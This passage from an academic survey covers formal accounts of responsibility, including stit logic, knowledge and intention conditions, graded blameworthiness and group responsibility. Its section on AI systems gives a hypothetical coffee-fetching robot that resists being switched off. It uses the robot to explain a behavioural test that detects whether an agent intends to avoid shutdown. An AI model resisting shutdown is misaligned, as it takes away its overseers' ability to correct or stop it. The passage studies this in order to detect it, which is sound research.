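In their basic forms, the four views give verdicts that don't depend on what the agent knew. A waiter who serves a poisoned drink gets the same verdict whether or not she knows about the poison. Agentive responsibility distinguishes these cases by adding a knowledge condition to a causal one. The verdict then depends on when we measure the agent's knowledge, and on whether the condition requires knowing that the outcome would happen or only that it could.

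### Knowledge at three times

*A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* measures an agent's knowledge at three times, with one operator for each. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) describes how the operators for these times build on one another. In the table, a situation is a starting state together with everyone's actions, and the filled dot in each symbol marks the time.

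| Operator | Time | The agent knows *p* if *p* is true in every situation that fits |
|---|---|---|
| K•◦◦ | before choosing | its information so far |
| K◦•◦ | after choosing | that information and its own actual action |
| K◦◦• | after all choices are public | that information and everyone's actual actions |

Each row adds a restriction, which can rule out situations but never add them, so the agent never knows less than in the row before. But an agent who learns all the choices may still not know the outcome. Carl, in the fog, can hear that all three men are pushing and not know whether the road ends at a cliff.

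Attribution depends on what the agent knows after it has chosen but before it learns what the others chose. Its knowledge before choosing is not a suitable basis because, as Naumov and Tao point out, an agent that has not yet settled on an action can know that an outcome will occur only by knowing that it is unavoidable. If we instead counted what the agent learns about the others' choices afterward, we would be judging it by information it could not have used.

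Guilt and pride come after the event, so they can depend on what people learn once all the choices are public. Suppose Adam and Ben push the heavy car over the cliff after Carl has gone home. When Adam has decided to push but does not yet know what Ben will do, he cannot know that the car will fall. Once he learns that Ben pushed too, he knows that it fell and that he could have saved it by waiting, which gives him grounds for guilt. Adam also cannot approve or disapprove of Ben until he knows what Ben did. Pride can sometimes come sooner. If Adam decides to wait, he knows immediately that his waiting guarantees the car will stay on the road.

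The 2014 logic cannot represent agents who discover only afterwards that they saw to an outcome. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen observe that if an agent knows this once all the choices are public, then in this logic it must already have known it when it chose. This is because whether an agent saw to something depends on the starting state and its own action, and learning the others' actions gives it no new information about either. The driver whose brake and accelerator a terrorist has swapped could therefore never find out who kept the car moving, although a real driver would quickly notice.

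To solve this, they place the last kind of knowledge one moment later, when the actions have taken effect and the agent can learn from the results. Their formula, XKY[*Ags*]X*p*, means that at the next moment (X) the agent knows (K) that, one moment earlier (Y), all the agents together saw to it that *p* would hold next.

They also object that agents in the 2014 logic always know which action they are performing. The logic cannot directly describe someone who activates one of two safety mechanisms without knowing which, so uncertainty about what one was doing can never count as an excuse. A modeller can partly avoid this by calling the action "activating the mechanism in his hand" and treating the identity of the mechanism as an unknown fact about the starting state. This does not help with a person who does not understand the act under any description. Ramírez Abarca recalls the M'Naghten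 rule, under which Kansas law at the time of the Clutter family murders excused a killer only if mental disease prevented knowledge of the nature of the act.

### Knowing what one makes certain

As Parker and colleagues define it, an agent bears agentive active responsibility for an outcome if:

- it is causally actively responsible for the outcome;
- from every starting state it considers possible, the outcome occurs in every joint plan in which it acts as it did.

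The second condition requires the causal guarantee to hold in every state that the agent cannot rule out. The actual starting state is always one of these, so the first condition adds only that the outcome was avoidable from there. Stit logicians express a similar idea by putting a knowledge operator in front of the stit operator. An agent knowingly sees to it that *p* if K[*i*]*p* is true, and does so unknowingly if [*i*]*p* is true but K[*i*]*p* is not. Ramírez Abarca quotes Broersen's remark that someone who sends an email may bring about many things without being aware of them.

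The example of the two self-driving vehicles at the junction shows how an agent's knowledge affects whether it is responsible. The first vehicle knows that the second is nearby but not whether it has already crossed. A vehicle that moves will cross unless the other is still on its own side and moves at the same time, in which case they collide and neither crosses. The table shows what happens if the first vehicle moves.

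| Where the second vehicle starts | The second vehicle moves | The second vehicle waits |
|---|---|---|
| it has already crossed | the first crosses | the first crosses |
| it has not crossed yet | they collide | the first crosses |

Suppose the second vehicle has already crossed, and the first moves. The first vehicle's move guarantees that it crosses, and it could have stayed where it was, so it is causally actively responsible for crossing. It is not agentively responsible, because it cannot rule out the bottom row, where a collision might have stopped it.

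If the first vehicle instead waits at every step, it is actively responsible for not crossing in both the causal and the agentive sense. Although it does not know what driving will lead to, it knows that waiting will keep it from crossing, because this happens wherever the second vehicle starts.

The result is also intuitive for the driver with the swapped pedals. Pressing the brake pedal guarantees that the sabotaged car keeps moving, but it would stop a normal car, and the driver cannot rule out that the car is normal. The driver is therefore actively responsible in the causal sense but not in the agentive sense.

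However, the requirement of certainty makes this excuse very easy to obtain. A poisoner who gives someone a lethal dose is not agentively actively responsible for the death if the poisoner cannot rule out that the victim has taken an antidote, even if that is very unlikely.

The definition also assumes that agents reason perfectly. Ramírez Abarca notes that agents in standard epistemic logic know every logical consequence of what they know. An agent that knows the rules of a complicated planning problem therefore "knows" that its plan guarantees a collision twenty steps later, even if working this out would take longer than the agent had to decide. This is a substantial idealisation for an artificial agent with limited computing time.

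An investigator can check for agentive active responsibility by testing for causal active responsibility and then solving one more planning problem for each starting state the agent considered possible. This requires evidence about which starting states the agent could rule out, but still none about what the other agents did.

### Must the outcome really have been avoidable?

Naumov and Tao define seeing-to-it under imperfect information in almost the same way. The agent must know, when it acts, that its action guarantees the outcome. The difference concerns outcomes that were going to happen anyway, for which they distinguish three possible conditions:

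- the agent did not know that the outcome was unavoidable;
- the outcome was avoidable;
- the agent knew that the outcome was avoidable.

Each condition is stricter than the one above it. Naumov and Tao adopt the weakest, while Parker and colleagues require the outcome to have actually been avoidable. Suppose someone shoots a terminally ill person without knowing that the person is about to die anyway. Under Naumov and Tao's condition, the shooter sees to the death, which they think fits the legal idea that responsibility combines a guilty act with a guilty mind. Under either stricter condition, the shooter does not see to the death.

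Their choice can give the shooter agentive responsibility without the causal responsibility it is supposed to build on. This happens if the death was unavoidable, because nobody was then causally responsible for it under the definitions of Parker and colleagues. Requiring that the outcome was actually avoidable prevents this. A modeller who still wants to hold the shooter responsible can describe the outcome as "the person dies of a gunshot wound", which was avoidable.

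### When it is enough that the outcome was possible

Passive and contributive responsibility do not require an agent to have forced the outcome, so for the agentive versions Parker and colleagues require only that the outcome was possible as far as the agent knew. Under this requirement, the agentive versions are identical to the causal ones, so anyone who is causally responsible for an outcome in either sense is also agentively responsible for it in the same sense.

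The proof is short:

1. The outcome occurred, so the actual starting state and the actual joint plan led to it.
2. The agent considered the actual starting state possible, because knowledge in this model is never mistaken.
3. The agent knew its own plan and considered every combination of the others' plans possible, including the one they carried out.
4. The agent knew the rules, so it knew that this state and these plans would lead to the outcome.

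The outcome was therefore possible as far as the agent knew. The proof does not depend on what the agent did or could have prevented, so it applies even to an idle bystander, and the knowledge condition never excludes anyone.

Weaker assumptions would not change this. Parker and colleagues assume for simplicity that agents know nothing about one another's plans. But agents who knew something about the others' plans still could not rule out the plans they actually followed, and agents unsure of the rules could not rule out the actual rules. As long as knowledge is never mistaken, no agent could have ruled out what actually happens. To get a different result, a model must include false beliefs, dangers the agent has never thought of, or some measure of likelihood.

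The result is hard to accept when someone acts in ignorance. The driver could have stopped the sabotaged car by pressing the accelerator, so the driver is causally passively responsible for its failure to stop. It follows that the driver is also agentively passively responsible, even though the case is meant to show that a person can be causally responsible without being agentively responsible.

The same thing happens in an example from Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, based on a *Mission: Impossible* film. Luther and Benji each have to cut a wire on one of two linked bombs at the same moment. The safe wire on each bomb is red if their colleague Ethan has activated that bomb's safety mechanism, and green if he has not. If he has activated neither mechanism, both bombs explode whichever wires Luther and Benji cut. Their radios have failed, so neither knows which mechanisms Ethan has activated.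 Both cut red, which is statistically the better choice. Ethan had activated only the mechanism for Benji's bomb, so Luther's bomb explodes.

In a second version, Luther has found out what Ethan did and cuts red because he secretly works for the terrorists. His cut guarantees that his bomb explodes in both versions, but he knows this only in the second. Ramírez Abarca concludes that Luther deserves blame only in the second version. Agentive active responsibility also applies only in that version. Agentive passive responsibility does not distinguish the two, because in both versions cutting green would have prevented the explosion and Luther knew that an explosion was possible.

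Parker and colleagues say it would be more intuitive to require that the outcome was reasonably likely from the agent's point of view. Their model cannot express this, because it has no probabilities, no plausibility ranking and no information about what the others will probably do. The change would excuse the driver, since few people have reason to suspect that a terrorist has swapped their pedals. It might not excuse the innocent Luther, whose excuse is that he did not know how to prevent the explosion. For all he knew, an explosion was quite likely whichever wire he cut, and he chose the better wire.

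### Knowing how to prevent the outcome

Naumov and Tao build this excuse into counterfactual responsibility. When agents lack information, an agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if:

- the outcome occurred;
- the agent had a single action that would have prevented the outcome, whatever the others did, in every state that the agent could not tell apart from the actual one.

The words "a single action" matter because an agent can know that an outcome is preventable without knowing how to prevent it. Suppose Luther hears that Ethan activated exactly one of the two mechanisms, but not which. Luther then knows that one of his two wires will keep his bomb from exploding, but he does not know how to prevent the explosion, because the red wire works in one possible state and the green wire in the other. In stit notation, K◇[*i*]¬*p* means that the agent knows it can prevent *p*,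 while ◇K[*i*]¬*p* means that it can knowingly prevent *p*. Ramírez Abarca likewise argues that people who knew an outcome was preventable, but not how to prevent it, have a good excuse.

Naumov and Tao apply both of their notions to the river case, where 80 kilograms of pollutant kills the fish. Company A dumps 100 kilograms and company B dumps 60. If A has full information, it is responsible in both senses. If A is unsure how much pollutant kills the fish, it loses one kind of responsibility or the other, depending on which possible lethal amounts it cannot tell apart.

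| Amounts that A cannot tell apart | Does A know that dumping will kill the fish? | Does A know how to prevent the deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| 80 kg and 120 kg | no, because at 120 kg they survive if B does not dump | yes, by not dumping |
| 80 kg and 50 kg | yes | no, because at 50 kg B's waste is enough |

A is counterfactually responsible for the deaths only in the top row and sees to them only in the bottom row, so the company's ignorance does not completely excuse it in either row. If A could not rule out any of the three amounts, it would escape both kinds of responsibility, because neither dumping nor holding back would have a certain result.

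*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) accounts for ignorance by requiring uniform strategies. A strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action in any two states the agent cannot tell apart. "Cut red if the mechanism is active and green if it is not" is not uniform for the innocent Luther, since he does not know whether it is active. But "cut green" is uniform, and in the actual state it would have kept his bomb from exploding whatever Benji did.

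Under their formal definition, the strategy only has to work from a state that actually arose, not from every state the agent considered possible. Luther was therefore able to prevent his bomb from exploding under this definition, but not under Naumov and Tao's condition, because for all he knew, cutting green might have set the bomb off. Uniformity prevents agents from using information they lack, but it does not require them to know that a strategy will work.

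An agent may also not know what others do. Yazdanpanah and colleagues imagine four leaders who each drop a pill into a king's wine. Two of the pills contain 1 and 3 grams of poison, and the other two contain 3 and 5 grams of antidote. Each gram of antidote cancels a gram of poison, but 4 grams of either left over is fatal. Together, the four pills leave 4 grams of antidote, which kills the king.

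The leader with 1 gram of poison and the leader with 3 grams of antidote could have saved the king by keeping their pills, since the other two pills together leave a surplus of only 2 grams of antidote. Yazdanpanah and colleagues do not hold this pair responsible, because the plan works only if the leader with 3 grams of poison drops his pill, and the pair did not know that he would. Had that leader kept his pill, the 5 grams of antidote in the remaining pill could have killed the king.

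That pill holds 5 grams, one more than the fatal amount. Requiring a strategy that works whatever the others do already accounts for this kind of ignorance, so Naumov and Tao's knowledge condition needs to cover only the starting state.

If responsibility requires certain knowledge, sometimes nobody is responsible. Naumov and Tao discuss execution by firing squad. If every rifle is loaded with a live round, each shooter knows that his shot will kill the prisoner, so each sees to it that the prisoner dies, though none could have prevented the death alone. If at least one rifle holds a blank and nobody knows which, no shooter knows that his own shot will kill, so none sees to it that the prisoner dies. No shooter is counterfactually responsible either, because even if only one rifle is live, the man holding it does not know that he could save the prisoner by not firing. He can tell from the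 recoil that his round was live, but both kinds of responsibility depend on what he knew before he fired.

An official procedure that Naumov and Tao quote calls for eight rifles, placed at random, with between one and three blanks, so each shooter has at least a five-in-eight chance of firing a live round. Under a standard of reasonable likelihood, a man who fired a live round could not use the chance of a blank as an excuse. Contributive responsibility, whose agentive version requires only possibility, also applies to every man who fired a live round, but not to those who fired blanks.

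An agent can also know how to prevent an outcome without having any reason to expect it. Suppose nobody else would have served the poisoned drink if the waiter had not. She knows that if she leaves the glass on the tray, the victim will not be poisoned by it, whether or not it contains poison. She therefore knows how to prevent the poisoning and is counterfactually responsible for it, although she does not suspect, and has no reason to suspect, that the drink is dangerous. Luther, by contrast, had reason to fear an explosion but did not know how to prevent it. A definition that excuses both of them has to take into account the likelihood of the outcome as well as the means of preventing it.

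## Whether knowledge is enough: intention, foreseen risk and duty

Different criminal offences require different states of mind. The American Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws, distinguishes acting purposefully, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. For strict liability offences, the offender's state of mind is irrelevant. Purpose requires more than knowledge, while recklessness, negligence and strict liability require less.

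### Degrees of guilty mind

Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, expresses most of these grades in stit logic by treating each one as the breach of a different duty. Suppose agent *i* has a duty to see to it that *p*, and let *V* mean that someone has committed a violation. The basic duty is:

□(¬[*i*]*p* → [*i*]*V*)

In words, if *i* does not see to it that *p*, then *i* sees to it that a violation occurs. Broersen assumes that actions take time, so [*i*] describes what the agent's choice makes true at the next moment. The formulas for the other duties differ only in the part before the arrow.

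His example is a train passenger with a dangerous contagious disease who sits down next to a stranger. Let *p* be "the stranger stays healthy". The table covers three versions of the case:

- In version A, she is infected and the stranger is certain to catch the disease, but for all she knows she is healthy and harmless.
- In version B, she knows that she is infected, but the stranger might move away in time.
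- In version C, she knows that she is infected and that he is certain to catch the disease.

| Grade | She commits a violation if | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strict liability | ¬[*i*]*p*: she does not ensure his health | yes | yes | yes |
| strict liability, weaker form | [*i*]¬*p*: she makes his infection certain | yes | no | yes |
| recklessly | ¬*K*[*i*]*p*: she does not knowingly ensure his health | yes | yes | yes |
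| between recklessly and knowingly | *K*¬[*i*]*p*: she knows that she is not ensuring his health | no | yes | yes |
| knowingly | *K*[*i*]¬*p*: she knows that she makes his infection certain | no | no | yes |

The first duty is so strict that, in version B, the passenger breaches it even if the stranger moves away and stays healthy, because she left it to him to protect himself. Broersen accepts this on the grounds that agents should not escape a duty by leaving others to fulfil it.

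The formula for recklessness fits the legal idea poorly. A reckless person is aware of a risk, but the passenger in version A breaches this duty without suspecting anything. A healthy passenger who cannot rule out that she is infected also breaches it, although she breaches neither form of strict liability. This conflicts with Broersen's own ranking, in which strict liability allows the fewest excuses. The formula in the next row is closer to recklessness, because it requires the passenger to know that her conduct leaves the stranger's health to chance.

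Broersen groups negligence with strict liability because neither depends on what the agent actually knew. For negligence, people can still argue about what a normal person would have foreseen. He leaves out acting purposefully because his logic has no operator for goals.

An agent who breaches any of these duties commits a violation, whether or not the agent knows that the breach is one. Replacing [*i*]*V* with *K*[*i*]*V* describes an agent who knows about the duty and so knowingly commits a violation by breaching it.

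### Adding intention and obligation

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, add an operator *I* for intention, which was missing from the top of the scale. Their models give each agent a collection of sets of possible situations, and each non-empty set represents one intention. The agent intends *p* if *p* is true throughout at least one of these non-empty sets. Any two of an agent's non-empty sets must overlap, so the agent cannot intend both *p* and its opposite.

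With this operator, each of Broersen's three categories of responsibility has its own formula. Ramírez Abarca's version from 2023 is stricter.

| Category | Ramírez Abarca and Broersen | Ramírez Abarca |
|---|---|---|
| causal | [*i*]*p* | [*i*]*p* ∧ ◇[*i*]¬*p* |
| informational | *K*[*i*]*p* | *K*[*i*]*p* ∧ ◇*K*[*i*]¬*p* |
| motivational | *I*[*i*]*p* | *K*[*i*]*p* ∧ *I*[*i*]*p* ∧ ◇*K*[*i*]¬*p* |

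The innocent Luther, who cuts the wrong wire without knowing it, is only causally responsible for the explosion, while the Luther who secretly works for the terrorists is responsible in all three ways. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) contains an intermediate case. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He is informationally responsible for the loss of the car, but not motivationally, because he did not aim to destroy it.

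The 2022 formula for motivational responsibility is too weak by itself, since *I*[*i*]*p* can be true of someone who tried and failed. The 2023 formula excludes failures by requiring knowledge, but that requirement also excludes some successes. Under this formula, a gunman who takes a difficult shot, means to kill and does kill is not motivationally responsible, because he did not know that he would hit.

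The 2023 formulas also require that the agent could have guaranteed the opposite outcome, which is a stronger condition than the avoidability that deliberative stit requires. In the firing squad with only live rounds, no man could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, so none of them is even causally responsible, even if he wanted the prisoner dead. Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that the requirement is lenient on blameworthy agents. He adopts it because it makes active responsibility imply passive responsibility, which keeps the system simple.

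His causal formula for omissions, *p* ∧ ◇[*i*]¬*p*, is the same as counterfactual responsibility. The informational version is:

*p* ∧ *K*¬[*i*]¬*p* ∧ ◇*K*[*i*]¬*p*

The condition is that the outcome occurred, the agent knew that it was not ensuring the opposite, and it could knowingly have ensured it. This excuses both the innocent Luther and the waiter who unknowingly serves a poisoned drink. As far as the waiter knows, the drink is harmless, so she does not know that she is failing to prevent a poisoning. Unfortunately, a waiter who is 99% sure that the drink contains poison has the same excuse.

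The model assigns a value to each history and uses these values to define obligation. An agent objectively ought to see to it that *p* if *p* results from all its best actions, given the facts. It subjectively ought to if *p* results from all the actions that are best given what it knows. An agent that fails to see to it that *p* when it ought to deserves blame, more if it fails knowingly and most if it fails intentionally as well. Ramírez Abarca ranks blame highest when the agent breaches both kinds of obligation, lower when it breaches only a subjective one, and lowest when it breaches only an objective one that its information did not reveal.

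Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, add a third kind of obligation, based on beliefs. In their example, a patient needs urgent surgery, but the anaesthetic will kill him if he has eaten in the past eight hours. He ate a full meal an hour before arriving, but his chart wrongly indicates that his stomach is empty. The anaesthesiologist relies on the chart and gives him the anaesthetic, and the patient dies. She caused his death, but they argue that she is not culpable, because she had good reason to believe that his stomach was empty. Given that belief, she even ought to have given the anaesthetic, since doing so had the highest expected value.

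Belief here means assigning probability 1, and unlike knowledge it can be false. The formulas do not represent whether the agent had good grounds for the belief, so a careless anaesthesiologist who felt equally certain without opening the chart would have had the same belief-based obligation.

### Blame for raising the chance of an outcome

A different approach replaces certainty with degrees of belief. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner, measures how much an agent's choice raised the chance of the outcome. For an action *a* and an alternative *b*, the difference is:

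δ = max(0, Pr(*p* if the agent does *a*) − Pr(*p* if the agent does *b*))

If *b* would have cost the agent more than *a*, the blame falls from δ to δ × (*N* − extra cost of *b*)/*N*. The number *N* is larger than the cost of any action, and the larger it is, the less costs matter. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest result across all alternatives. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but the cost can bring his blameworthiness close to 0.

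This measure distinguishes cases that the knowledge formulas treat alike. If we ignore costs, a waiter who thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the drink contains poison has a blameworthiness of 0.001, while one who is 99% sure has a blameworthiness of 0.99. If Luther thinks that cutting the red wire has a 40% chance of setting off the bomb and cutting the green wire has a 60% chance, his blameworthiness for cutting the red wire is 0.

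The probabilities need not be the agent's own. Someone who drives after several beers may believe that an accident is very unlikely, and a doctor may think a medicine is safe because she never read its warning. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities she would have had if she had read it. Their measure can therefore cover negligence, which the stit formulas can treat only as strict liability.

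Blameworthiness in this sense does not depend on intention. In the trolley problem, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one is fully blameworthy for the one death, although most people think diverting it is reasonable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that others might use the word "responsible" instead of "blameworthy" here.

They define intention separately, using the agent's preferences. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. Bob would still burn his garage if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, but he would not if the insurance money were already his. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

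This simple test fails when an agent has two sufficient reasons to act. Suppose Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and either death would be worth it to him. He would still plant it if either of them were certain to die anyway, so by this test he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would leave the agent with no reason to prefer its action. For Louis, this set contains both deaths, so he intends each.

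Whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on how finely the modeller divides events. In a variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the five people, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the loop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person at the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the person intends to kill him.

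Lawyers call what Bob wants "direct intent". The broader legal notion of "indirect intent" also covers side effects that someone knows are almost certain to follow from what they directly intend, so Bob has indirect intent to destroy the car.

### Three definitions compared

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate parts of moral responsibility, because they do not think it clear how to combine them. Sander Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, combines causation with belief and leaves intention out. On his definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if:

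- its action caused the outcome;
- it believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left the outcome equally likely but made it less likely that the agent caused it.

For the first condition, he traces chains of NESS causes from the action to the outcome. He also requires that some alternative action would not have led to the outcome along the same path or part of it. Without this requirement, an assassin who does not shoot can count as a cause of a death that a second assassin brings about.

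The second condition combines two rival ideas. Braham and van Hees ask whether the agent failed to minimise its chance of causing the outcome, while Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask whether it failed to minimise the chance of the outcome. Beckers builds a definition of responsibility from each, pairing the first with NESS causes and the second with Halpern's definition of actual cause. The table shows who is responsible when the first definition's NESS test follows causes through intermediate steps.

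| Case | From Braham and van Hees | From Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a firing squad shoots, and each man was certain that the others would | all | nobody | all |
| a gang leader orders his gang to shoot a victim, and they all fire at once | all | only the leader | all |
| A loads B's gun, B does not fire, and C kills the prisoner only because B did not fire | not A | A as well as C | not A |
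| an assassin turns on a bomb that another assassin would probably have set off | not the assassin | the assassin | the assassin |

The gang and loaded-gun examples concern causation. Under Halpern's definition, the gang members' shots are not causes, because the leader's order alone makes the difference between death and survival. Loading the gun is also part of a cause under this definition, even though nobody fired it. Beckers rejects both results.

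The disagreement in the bomb example is about belief. The bomb has two switches and three detonators. The first works only if switch 1 is on and switch 2 is off, the second only if switch 2 is on and switch 1 is off, and the third whenever switch 1 is on. An assassin controls switch 2 and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that his colleague will turn on switch 1. He turns on switch 2, his colleague leaves switch 1 off, and the second detonator sets off the bomb.

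| His choice | Switch 1 is on (0.6) | Switch 1 is off (0.4) | Chance of an explosion | Chance that his choice causes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| switch 2 on | explosion, which his choice does not cause | explosion, which his choice causes | 1 | 0.4 |
| switch 2 off | explosion, which his choice helps to cause | no explosion | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first detonator works only if switch 2 is off, so leaving the switch off can help cause the explosion. The assassin lowered his chance of causing the explosion from 0.6 to 0.4 by turning it on, so he is not responsible by Braham and van Hees's standard. But he also raised the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, which gives him a blameworthiness of 0.4 if the two choices cost the same. Beckers concludes that avoiding the outcome should take priority over avoiding being its cause.

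This counterexample works only if the model includes the detonators. Braham and van Hees's games include only the switches and the result, and the bomb explodes whenever at least one switch is on. In such a game, turning on switch 2 is certain to be a cause of the explosion and leaving it off never is, so the assassin is responsible. The case is therefore an objection to combining their belief condition with a more detailed account of causes, not to their original definition.

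The firing squad is why Beckers's belief condition has a second half. No marksman thinks his shot changes the prisoner's chances, so nobody is responsible under a test based only on those chances, which Beckers finds unacceptable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend a similar result in Frankfurt's example. If Jones is certain that Black would otherwise make him kill Smith, Jones's blameworthiness for Smith's death is 0, even though he intends it. They compare him to someone who votes for a candidate whom the army would install anyway, and add that nobody could be certain of this in real life. But a marksman can be almost certain that his nine trained colleagues will kill the prisoner, and each man would then have almost no blame under their definition. Under Beckers's definition, Jones and the marksmen are responsible even if they are certain.

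Beckers's yes-or-no definition has its own difficulty with small risks. A waiter who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a drink is poisoned also believes that not serving it would make a poisoning slightly less likely. If she serves it and it is poisoned, she counts as responsible under the definition, although Beckers's separate measure of degree makes her responsibility tiny. The definition also uses the agent's own probabilities, so the doctor who never read the warning is not responsible if she was sure that the medicine was harmless.

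### What can one check in an AI system?

Beckers designed his definition both for judging current AI systems and for those systems to use in making decisions. He therefore requires only a minimal notion of agency. The system needs a set of possible actions, and any action that results from its program running correctly counts as under its control. This avoids the debate about free will and the need to say what the system wants. He treats responsibility as weaker than blame or praise, and accepts that definitions of blame and praise might also need intention.

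Ward and colleagues argue that intention is too important to leave out, because manipulation, deception and legal responsibility all depend on it. Researchers have avoided the term for AI systems, and one group defined lying by language models without mentioning intent because nobody had clearly defined it for such models. According to Ward and colleagues, existing logics do not help because they usually take intention as a basic notion and do not combine easily with machine learning. In the stit logic above, for example, the modeller supplies the sets that represent an agent's intentions, so we cannot use the formulas to find out what a trained system is aiming at.

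Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition derives intentions from preferences, but it assumes the agent maximises expected utility. They admit that agents do not simply "have" complete sets of probabilities and utilities, and that maximising expected utility may not be the right rule. Ward and colleagues add that under this definition an agent can intend an outcome it does not believe it can influence.

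They correct this and propose a test based on behaviour. An agent intends its action to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Suppose a robot fetching coffee resists people's attempts to switch it off. An investigator can guarantee that the robot will stay on even if it doesn't resist, and see whether it stops resisting. If it does, it was resisting in order to stay on, as a means of getting the coffee.

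Ward and colleagues apply the test to language models and to reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards. They prove that the test matches their definition of intention, which is based on the agent's beliefs and utilities, if the agent adapts optimally to such changes and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. A trained system may not meet these conditions. For example, a robot that keeps resisting shutdown out of habit, even once nobody can switch it off, would appear from the test never to have intended to avoid shutdown.

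Beckers's definition avoids this problem but still requires the system's probabilities. An investigator can read them from a planner that stores explicit estimates, but a language model may have none to inspect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's option of using the probabilities the agent should have had would remove the need to find out what the system believed. But people would then have to agree on what a reasonable system would have believed, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not expect people to agree even on what a reasonable person would have believed.

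## When a group is responsible and what follows for its members

Most of the definitions of knowledge, belief and intention above apply to one agent at a time. When several agents bring about an outcome together, accounts differ on whether the group itself can be responsible. Parker and colleagues use coalitions only to determine the responsibility of individuals, whereas in stit logic a group can itself see to an outcome.

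### Keeping idle members out

In stit logic, if a group sees to something, so does every larger group that contains it. Sergot (2021) points out that the set of all agents therefore sees to everything that any group sees to. An investigator who learns only that "everyone" saw to the car's fall cannot tell from this which agents were involved.

Belnap and Perloff (1993), in *In the realm of agents*, distinguish plain joint agency from strict joint agency, in which every participant is essential. Sergot expresses the strict notion as a minimality condition. A group strictly sees to it that *p* if:

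- the group deliberatively sees to it that *p*;
- no smaller group within it does.

The table applies this to the heavy car when Adam, Ben and Carl push, two pushes are enough, and Dan stands by.

| Group | Do its actions suffice for the fall? | Would they still suffice if some member left? | Does it strictly see to the fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | no | no | no |
| Adam and Ben | yes | no | yes |
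| Adam, Ben and Dan | yes | yes, without Dan | no |
| Adam, Ben and Carl | yes | yes, without any one of them | no |

Each pair of pushers qualifies, but the trio does not. Sergot calls the members of the minimal groups contributors and everyone else bystanders, so the three pushers are contributors and Dan is a bystander. The contributors are exactly the agents who bear contributive responsibility, so on this account every member of a strictly responsible group is also responsible as an individual.

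Belnap and Perloff also prove that strict joint agency is itself agentive. Roughly, a group that strictly sees to an outcome also strictly sees to it that it does so, and in this respect it resembles a single agent. In Sergot's version the argument is short. Suppose Carl has gone home, and Adam and Ben strictly see to the fall. Whether they do so depends only on their two choices, so those choices guarantee that they do. Adam's choice alone cannot guarantee this, because it would then guarantee the fall as well.

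If a responsible group must be minimal, the contributors taken together may not count as one. Suppose a board of seven votes unanimously to close a factory, and four votes would have been enough. Each of the 35 possible sets of four members strictly sees to the closure, but the full board does not, even though most people would say that the board closed the factory. This is because the minimality condition identifies the smallest sets of actions that were enough, rather than who acted as a body.

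### Groups that could have prevented the outcome

Minimal groups also appear in accounts based on prevention. Bulling and Dastani, in *Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings*, count a group as responsible for an outcome if it has the power to prevent it whatever the others do. They give two versions:

- A group is weakly responsible if it has this power and no smaller group within it does.
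- A group is responsible if it has this power and is contained in every other group that has it.

There can be several weakly responsible groups but at most one responsible group, and often there is none. In Bulling and Dastani's example, two drivers will crash if both drive, unless a relative of the second driver poisons him first. Either driver can prevent the crash by waiting, and the relative can prevent it with the poison. Each of the three is weakly responsible alone, so no weakly responsible group is contained in all the others, and no group is responsible. Bulling and Dastani stress that their notion has no moral content, since nobody would seriously recommend poisoning the driver.

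They also identify group members whom nobody could replace. A subgroup is "crucial" if replacing it with a set of agents that leaves out any of its members would never give a weakly responsible group. Suppose an outcome can be prevented either by agents 1, 2 and 3 together or by agents 2 and 4. Agent 2 is crucial in both groups, but the pair 1 and 3 is not crucial in the first, because agent 4 can replace them.

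Yazdanpanah and colleagues apply minimality to outcomes that have already occurred. A group is responsible if, at some point in the history, it had a uniform strategy for preventing the outcome and no smaller group within it ever did. In their example of the poisoned king, the leaders are here called North (1 gram of poison), East (3 grams of poison), West (3 grams of antidote) and South (5 grams of antidote). The king's death required a surplus of 4 grams of poison or antidote, and four groups are responsible for it.

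| Group | How it could have saved the king | The most that could then be left over |
|---|---|---|
| North and South | both keep their pills | 3 grams of poison or 3 of antidote |
| East and South | both keep their pills | 1 gram of poison or 3 of antidote |
| West and South | West drops his pill and South keeps his | 1 gram of poison or 3 of antidote |
| North, East and West | East drops his pill and the others keep theirs | 3 grams of poison or 2 of antidote |

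North, West and South together could also have saved him, but West and South could have done so without North, so Yazdanpanah and colleagues treat North as an "excess" member of that group.

Under strict joint agency, by contrast, West and South are responsible for the king's death. They put in 8 grams of antidote, which leaves at least 4 grams even if both poison pills go in. They are the only minimal group whose actions were enough to kill him. North and East are bystanders, although they put poison in his wine, because the poison only reduced the surplus antidote that killed him.

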